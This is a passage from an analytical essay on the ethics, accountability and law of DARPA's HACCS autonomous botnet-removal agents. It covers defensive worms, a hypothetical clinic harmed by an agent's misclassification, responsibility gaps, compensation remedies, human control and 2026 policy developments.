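Testing has a similar limit. The FBI could test its Exchange command on its own server because it knew what it would find on the others, but nobody can do the same for an unknown ventilator on an unknown network. DARPA did plan for contractors to hand over data and prototypes so that it and the Air Force Research Laboratory could validate the results independently.

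*Hitchhiking Vaccine* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents ECHO, a later tool that DARPA partly funded. ECHO analyzes malware that downloads extra code from its controllers, then generates a replacement download that removes the malware or warns the user. Authorities with legal permission would redirect the malware's requests to their own server, which would deliver the replacement. This requires no separate break-in to the device. It also avoids most of the false-alarm problem, because clean devices don't request the download.

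Zhang and colleagues found that ECHO could deal with 523 of 702 samples of Android malware, removing 470 (67 percent) and only warning the user about the other 53. Georgia Tech, where most of the team works, overstates this result by describing ECHO as 75 percent effective at removing botnets. The team had also selected the samples because they could run code from a remote server. The team ran all the tests in an isolated sandbox, on devices that the lab owned.

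Zhang and colleagues advise responders to evaluate side effects carefully and to get users' consent whenever possible, but they did not measure side effects themselves. The 523 samples are good evidence that the method can reach the malware, but not that it leaves the rest of the phone undisturbed. Avoiding side effects would also be harder on hospital equipment than on a phone.

Giving owners time to act is another safeguard, and it can make a clean-up less effective. Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems*, modeled a defensive worm, inspired by AntibIoTic, that spreads at the same time as a malicious one. The defensive worm enters a device, notifies the owner and waits. Owners respond by patching at a rate γ. If they don't, the worm activates at a rate ε and begins spreading at a rate β. It eventually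 patches the device and deletes itself, at a rate μ. Early on, each copy reaches on average this many new devices:

R = (β/μ) × ε/(ε + γ)

When every device can reach every other, the share of devices that end up protected, p, satisfies p = 1 − e^(−Rp), so the worm protects a large share only if R is above 1. If β/μ = 2, a worm that never waits has an R of 2 and ends up protecting about 80 percent of devices. If it waits, on average, as long as owners take to respond, R drops to 1 and the worm dies out before protecting a sizable share. Even a worm that never waits has to spread considerably faster than the malicious worm to stop a botnet from forming at all. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that an effective defensive worm has to be intrusive, and suggest coordinated automatic patching as a safer alternative.

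Their result applies only partly to HACCS. In the model, waiting for owners makes the defensive worm less effective, partly because a device that its owner patches promptly never helps the worm spread. A HACCS operator could send agents into each network from outside and would not need one household's router to reach the next, so an owner who responded quickly would leave the operator with less to do. The model also leaves out side effects, so it cannot show whether the extra protection from a more intrusive worm would justify the damage. Waiting would still give the attacker more time to use the botnet. With a hospital, the delay would usually be justified, because a day gives the staff a chance to move a patient to another machine.

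## Accountability and human control, compared with autonomous weapons

In a hypothetical case, a receptionist's PC at a small clinic has an implant, and a US agency sends in a HACCS agent. A senior official has approved the agent's operating rules, which forbid it to touch medical equipment. The agent finds a server that holds the patients' medication records. It misidentifies the server from its fingerprint as an ordinary office machine, and mistakes the server's regular exchanges with a backup service for botnet traffic. The agent shuts down the program responsible, the database fails, and the records are unavailable for two days. A nurse who can't see a patient's record gives the patient a drug that causes a severe allergic reaction.

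The agent followed all its rules, so nobody can blame the injury on a malfunction. Responsibility might fall on the programmers, DARPA, the agency that sent the agent or the official who approved the rules.

The programmers built what their contract required. If they reported honestly how often the agent misidentifies devices, it would be odd to blame them for an error they had predicted. They would deserve blame if they had hidden a weakness or never looked for one.

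At DARPA's bidders' briefing, someone asked whether true cyber defense requires authority to go on the offensive. Keromytis replied that "Doctrine, operational authorities, and legal framework are outside the technical scope" of the program. The partners who received the technology would bring the legal authority to use it. This is a normal division of labor for a research agency, and it rightly leaves responsibility for entering a clinic's network with whoever decides to do so. But DARPA keeps some responsibility for the design, because some of the choices that hurt the clinic were technical. DARPA set the accuracy targets and planned no work on contacting owners, so a partner that wanted to call the clinic first would have had to arrange that itself.

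That leaves the agency and its official, who chose to send the agent and could have asked how often it makes mistakes. A well-known argument in the ethics of autonomous machines implies that blaming even them might be unfair, although they seem the obvious people to hold responsible.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, writing about machines that learn. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control. He adds that a learning machine changes its behavior through experience, so neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict or control what it will do. If both premises are true, the makers and operators aren't responsible for what the machine does, and because the machine can't be responsible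 either, nobody is.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons, asking whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices are the programmer's. The officer gave the order but did not control which target the weapon chose. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow also holds that waging war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

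The weak point in the argument is the step from unpredictable behavior to the conclusion that no one is responsible. Anyone who had read the test results could have predicted that the agent would eventually shut down an important server, even if nobody could have predicted which one. Someone who releases a dog that bites one stranger in a thousand is responsible for the bite without knowing in advance whom it will bite. Likewise, an official who knows an agent's limits and sends it anyway is responsible for taking that risk with other people's machines.

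Sparrow anticipates a version of this reply, in which the officer accepts the risk of an autonomous weapon just as officers accept that artillery shells sometimes miss. Sparrow answers that a weapon that really chooses its own targets isn't like a shell that lands in the wrong place. That may be true of some future machine with reasons of its own, but it is much less plausible for a HACCS agent, whose goal and limits come entirely from people and whose mistake about the server was an ordinary misclassification.

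So the clinic case probably has the familiar problem of responsibility divided among too many people, rather than a true responsibility gap. The programmers can point to the specification, DARPA to the partner, the agency to the approved rules, and the official to the test results. An agency could avoid most of this by naming one person before launch to answer for the whole operation.

In another case, nobody deserves blame. Suppose the testing was thorough, the error rate was tiny, the botnet was about to attack a power company, and the official weighed all this carefully. The patient still had a severe allergic reaction, and the clinic still lost two days of work.

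### Who pays, and who finds out

Unlike blame, a duty to compensate doesn't have to depend on fault. Many legal systems make people who use explosives pay for the damage even when they took every precaution, because they chose to impose the risk and their neighbors did not. That reasoning fits HACCS well. The operator acts for the public's benefit and the clinic never agreed to take part, so it is fairer for taxpayers to cover the loss than for the clinic to absorb it.

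An American clinic, by contrast, would probably rely on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the United States for the negligence of its employees. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military sonic boom, that the act does not cover liability without fault, so the clinic would have to prove negligence. It would also face an exception for "discretionary" functions, which protects officials' policy judgments, even poor ones. The courts don't apply that exception when an employee has broken a specific mandatory rule, so the clinic would have a better claim if the operation had violated the rules of operation.

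The closest precedent may be a 2017 raid in which FBI agents looking for a gang member broke into the wrong house in Atlanta, the home of an innocent family. The family sued, and in *Martin v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court revived the case but left a lower court to decide whether the discretionary-function exception protects the government. Suing the programmers would be no easier, because contractors that build military equipment to detailed government specifications have their own defense.

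A clinic in Brazil would be worse off, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake was made in the United States. The Foreign Claims Act lets the US military pay people abroad for damage from its noncombat activities, usually up to $100,000. But payment is at the military's discretion, a refusal can't normally be challenged in court, and it is unclear whether a HACCS clean-up would count as noncombat. Most infected devices were outside US jurisdiction, so most of the people HACCS might have harmed would have had this weaker remedy at best.

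All of these remedies depend on the clinic knowing what happened. To the clinic, the agent's mistake looks like a database crash. The clinic might blame its technician or its software vendor, and the patient might sue the nurse. Secrecy could therefore lead to innocent people losing their jobs. Even a clinic that suspected the government would struggle to prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to.

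The operator might not find out either, because an agent that exits cleanly after shutting down the wrong program would presumably report success. Unless somebody checks on the clinic afterward, the people who could correct the fingerprinting won't learn of the mistake, and the agent will repeat it at the next clinic with the same software.

Owners not knowing who changed their devices is the easiest part of the problem to fix. Stealth was a low priority for HACCS, so the agent could leave a message on each device it changed, giving the agency's name, the time and a telephone number. An agency with good reason to hide an operation could delay the message, as the FBI did with its Exchange warrants. An agency that planned never to send one would be relying on its victims' ignorance to avoid compensating them.

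### What human control would require

Identifying who is responsible for the injury afterward doesn't help the patient much, so the debate on autonomous weapons has also produced a demand for meaningful human control beforehand. This means that people should keep enough control over a system to direct it and answer for what it does. The British organization Article 36 introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013. It argued that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that people don't exercise enough control if they press a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. By September 2025, 42 states had endorsed the phrase in a joint statement, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

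In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more precisely. They set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve every action. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

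The agent in the clinic does poorly on tracking. The official had a good reason for the rule about medical equipment, to keep patients safe, but the agent responded only to a label that usually goes along with that reason. The server wasn't obviously medical equipment, but patients depended on it, and a nurse could have explained this in a sentence. The agent had no way of hearing from the clinic's staff, so it couldn't respond to the reasons of the people who knew most.

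Whether an injury can be traced to someone who understood the risk depends on how the agency prepares. The programmers know how fingerprinting fails but not where the agency will send the agent. The official who signs off on the operation knows where it is going but may know little about fingerprinting. DARPA planned "a quantitative framework" for using the agents safely, reliably and effectively, which could bring this knowledge together. The injury can be traced to the official if he or she reads there that a certain share of critical servers look like office machines and signs anyway, but not if the official sees only a statement that the agent has passed its tests.

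Some military researchers doubt that people can closely supervise defensive agents. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) set out a NATO research group's design for software that hunts malware on military vehicles, ships and drones. They want a remote controller to be able to observe, direct and modify the agent, but expect this to be "often impossible" because an enemy may jam communications or a unit may have to keep radio silence. They accept that the agent may break a friendly computer, and weigh this against the death and destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

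That argument supports HACCS less than it might seem to. The agent in Kott and colleagues' design takes destructive action only on the computer where it resides. It moves only between friendly computers, and only under exceptional conditions. They say the old criticisms of "good viruses" don't apply to it because of these limits and its purely military use. A HACCS agent would enter strangers' networks, so those criticisms do apply to it. The communications problem is also different, because a botnet is useful to its controller only if commands can reach the infected devices. An agent on the same network could therefore usually send a question to its operators.

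HACCS would lack the people to approve action on every network. At one minute each, approving a million networks would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and a minute isn't long enough to learn anything about a clinic that runs one of them. But an agency could have its software agents refer only some networks to a person. If they referred one in a hundred, and each took ten minutes to review, ten people could finish in about a month. A government that can pay for the rest of the system could afford this.

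Referrals would not have protected the clinic, though, because the agent was confident about the server and would have had no reason to ask. A person looking at the same fingerprint might also have missed the mistake. The better protection is to release the agent into a few hundred networks, contact some of the owners to find out what broke, and only then continue. Approving the rules in advance is probably enough for a limited action that is easy to undo, such as blocking an implant's traffic on a home router, as long as the official knows the error rate and can stop the campaign. It isn't enough for acting against a whole botnet at once when nobody has checked the results from the first networks.

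### How far the comparison with weapons holds

The strongest objections to autonomous weapons concern killing. Many people think it is an affront to human dignity for a machine to decide that a person should die, even if it decides correctly. A HACCS agent makes no such decision, and its typical mistake leaves a router needing a restart. Sparrow's premise also concerns deaths in war. It would be far too strict for ordinary repairs, because it would forbid every automatic software update for which nobody could be blamed if it went wrong.

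Most of the agent's effects are also reversible, at least on the device itself. The clinic can restore its database but can't undo the allergic reaction, so the comparison with weapons becomes closer as more people depend on a device.

Speed is a good reason for autonomy in missile defense, where a person has seconds to respond, but a weaker one in HACCS. DARPA wanted botnet detection in real time or close to it because attacks are often short. But an implant may have been on the clinic's PC for months before anyone uses it, which leaves plenty of time to call the clinic. The case for acting without a person is strongest once an attack has begun.

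HACCS is arguably more worrying than many weapons in terms of scale, because an agent can be copied for almost nothing, whereas a missile costs money and can be fired only once. An error in the agent is also repeated in every copy. If 400 clinics run the same records software, an agent that misreads one server may misread all 400 on the same night, before the first clinic has worked out what went wrong.

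HACCS and autonomous weapons also affect different people. The law of war permits attacks on enemy combatants and tolerates some harm to civilians nearby, but the clinic's staff are civilians in a neutral network, possibly in a country at peace with the United States. When a bidder asked how the owner of a "target" network differed from that of a gray one, Keromytis answered that "there is no meaningful difference" for the purposes of the program. This makes sense as engineering, because the agent does the same work in either network. But an owner who takes part in an attack is morally very different from one whose receptionist opened a malicious attachment.

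HACCS would also have operated in peacetime, when its operator couldn't easily appeal to the battlefield trade-off that Kott and colleagues rely on. The standards for police work fit it better. People expect the police to get outside authorization for a search, to notify them afterward, and to pay for the damage if they break down the wrong door. A system like HACCS would have had more difficulty meeting these expectations than complying with a ban on autonomous weapons.

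### The rules in late 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, did not apply to HACCS because it excluded autonomous cyberspace systems. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in May 2017, was in force when DARPA announced the program and contained this exclusion. Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept it. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Military cyber operations have separate, largely secret approval procedures.

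According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appears to be public. On September 23, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still listed revising the review requirements among the "fashionable remedies" for slow procurement. CSIS wants the directive to cover any software that selects targets and directs force, but its concern is software that commands drones and other weapons, not agents that remove malware.

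Deleting the cyberspace exclusion from the 2023 directive might change less than expected. The directive exempts from senior review autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and a HACCS agent would arguably fit that description, though the requirement of human judgment would still apply. The Defense Department's 2020 AI principles may be more useful, since they aren't limited to weapons. They call for AI that people can audit and for the ability to shut down a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

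International law is unlikely to fill the gap soon. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Three weeks later, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the talks will continue until 2028, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Even a successful treaty would probably not cover HACCS, because the talks are about lethal weapons.

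Japan has gone further on the more relevant question of who approves entry into somebody else's computer. Under its active cyber defense law, passed in May 2025, the police and the Self-Defense Forces may access and neutralize servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, whose members the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. In an emergency they can notify the commission afterward instead. These powers were due to take effect in late 2026, and the law's provisions on monitoring communications in 2027.

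The law was written for operations that officials direct, not for agents that choose their own route through a network. But a standing commission has advantages over a judge who sees one warrant application. It can employ technical experts, compare an operation's results with what the agency promised, and refuse the next request if the results were bad. If it had looked only at the rules and the fingerprint, it would have approved the clinic operation too. It would also have needed to ask what happened in the first hundred networks and whether anyone had called the owners to check.
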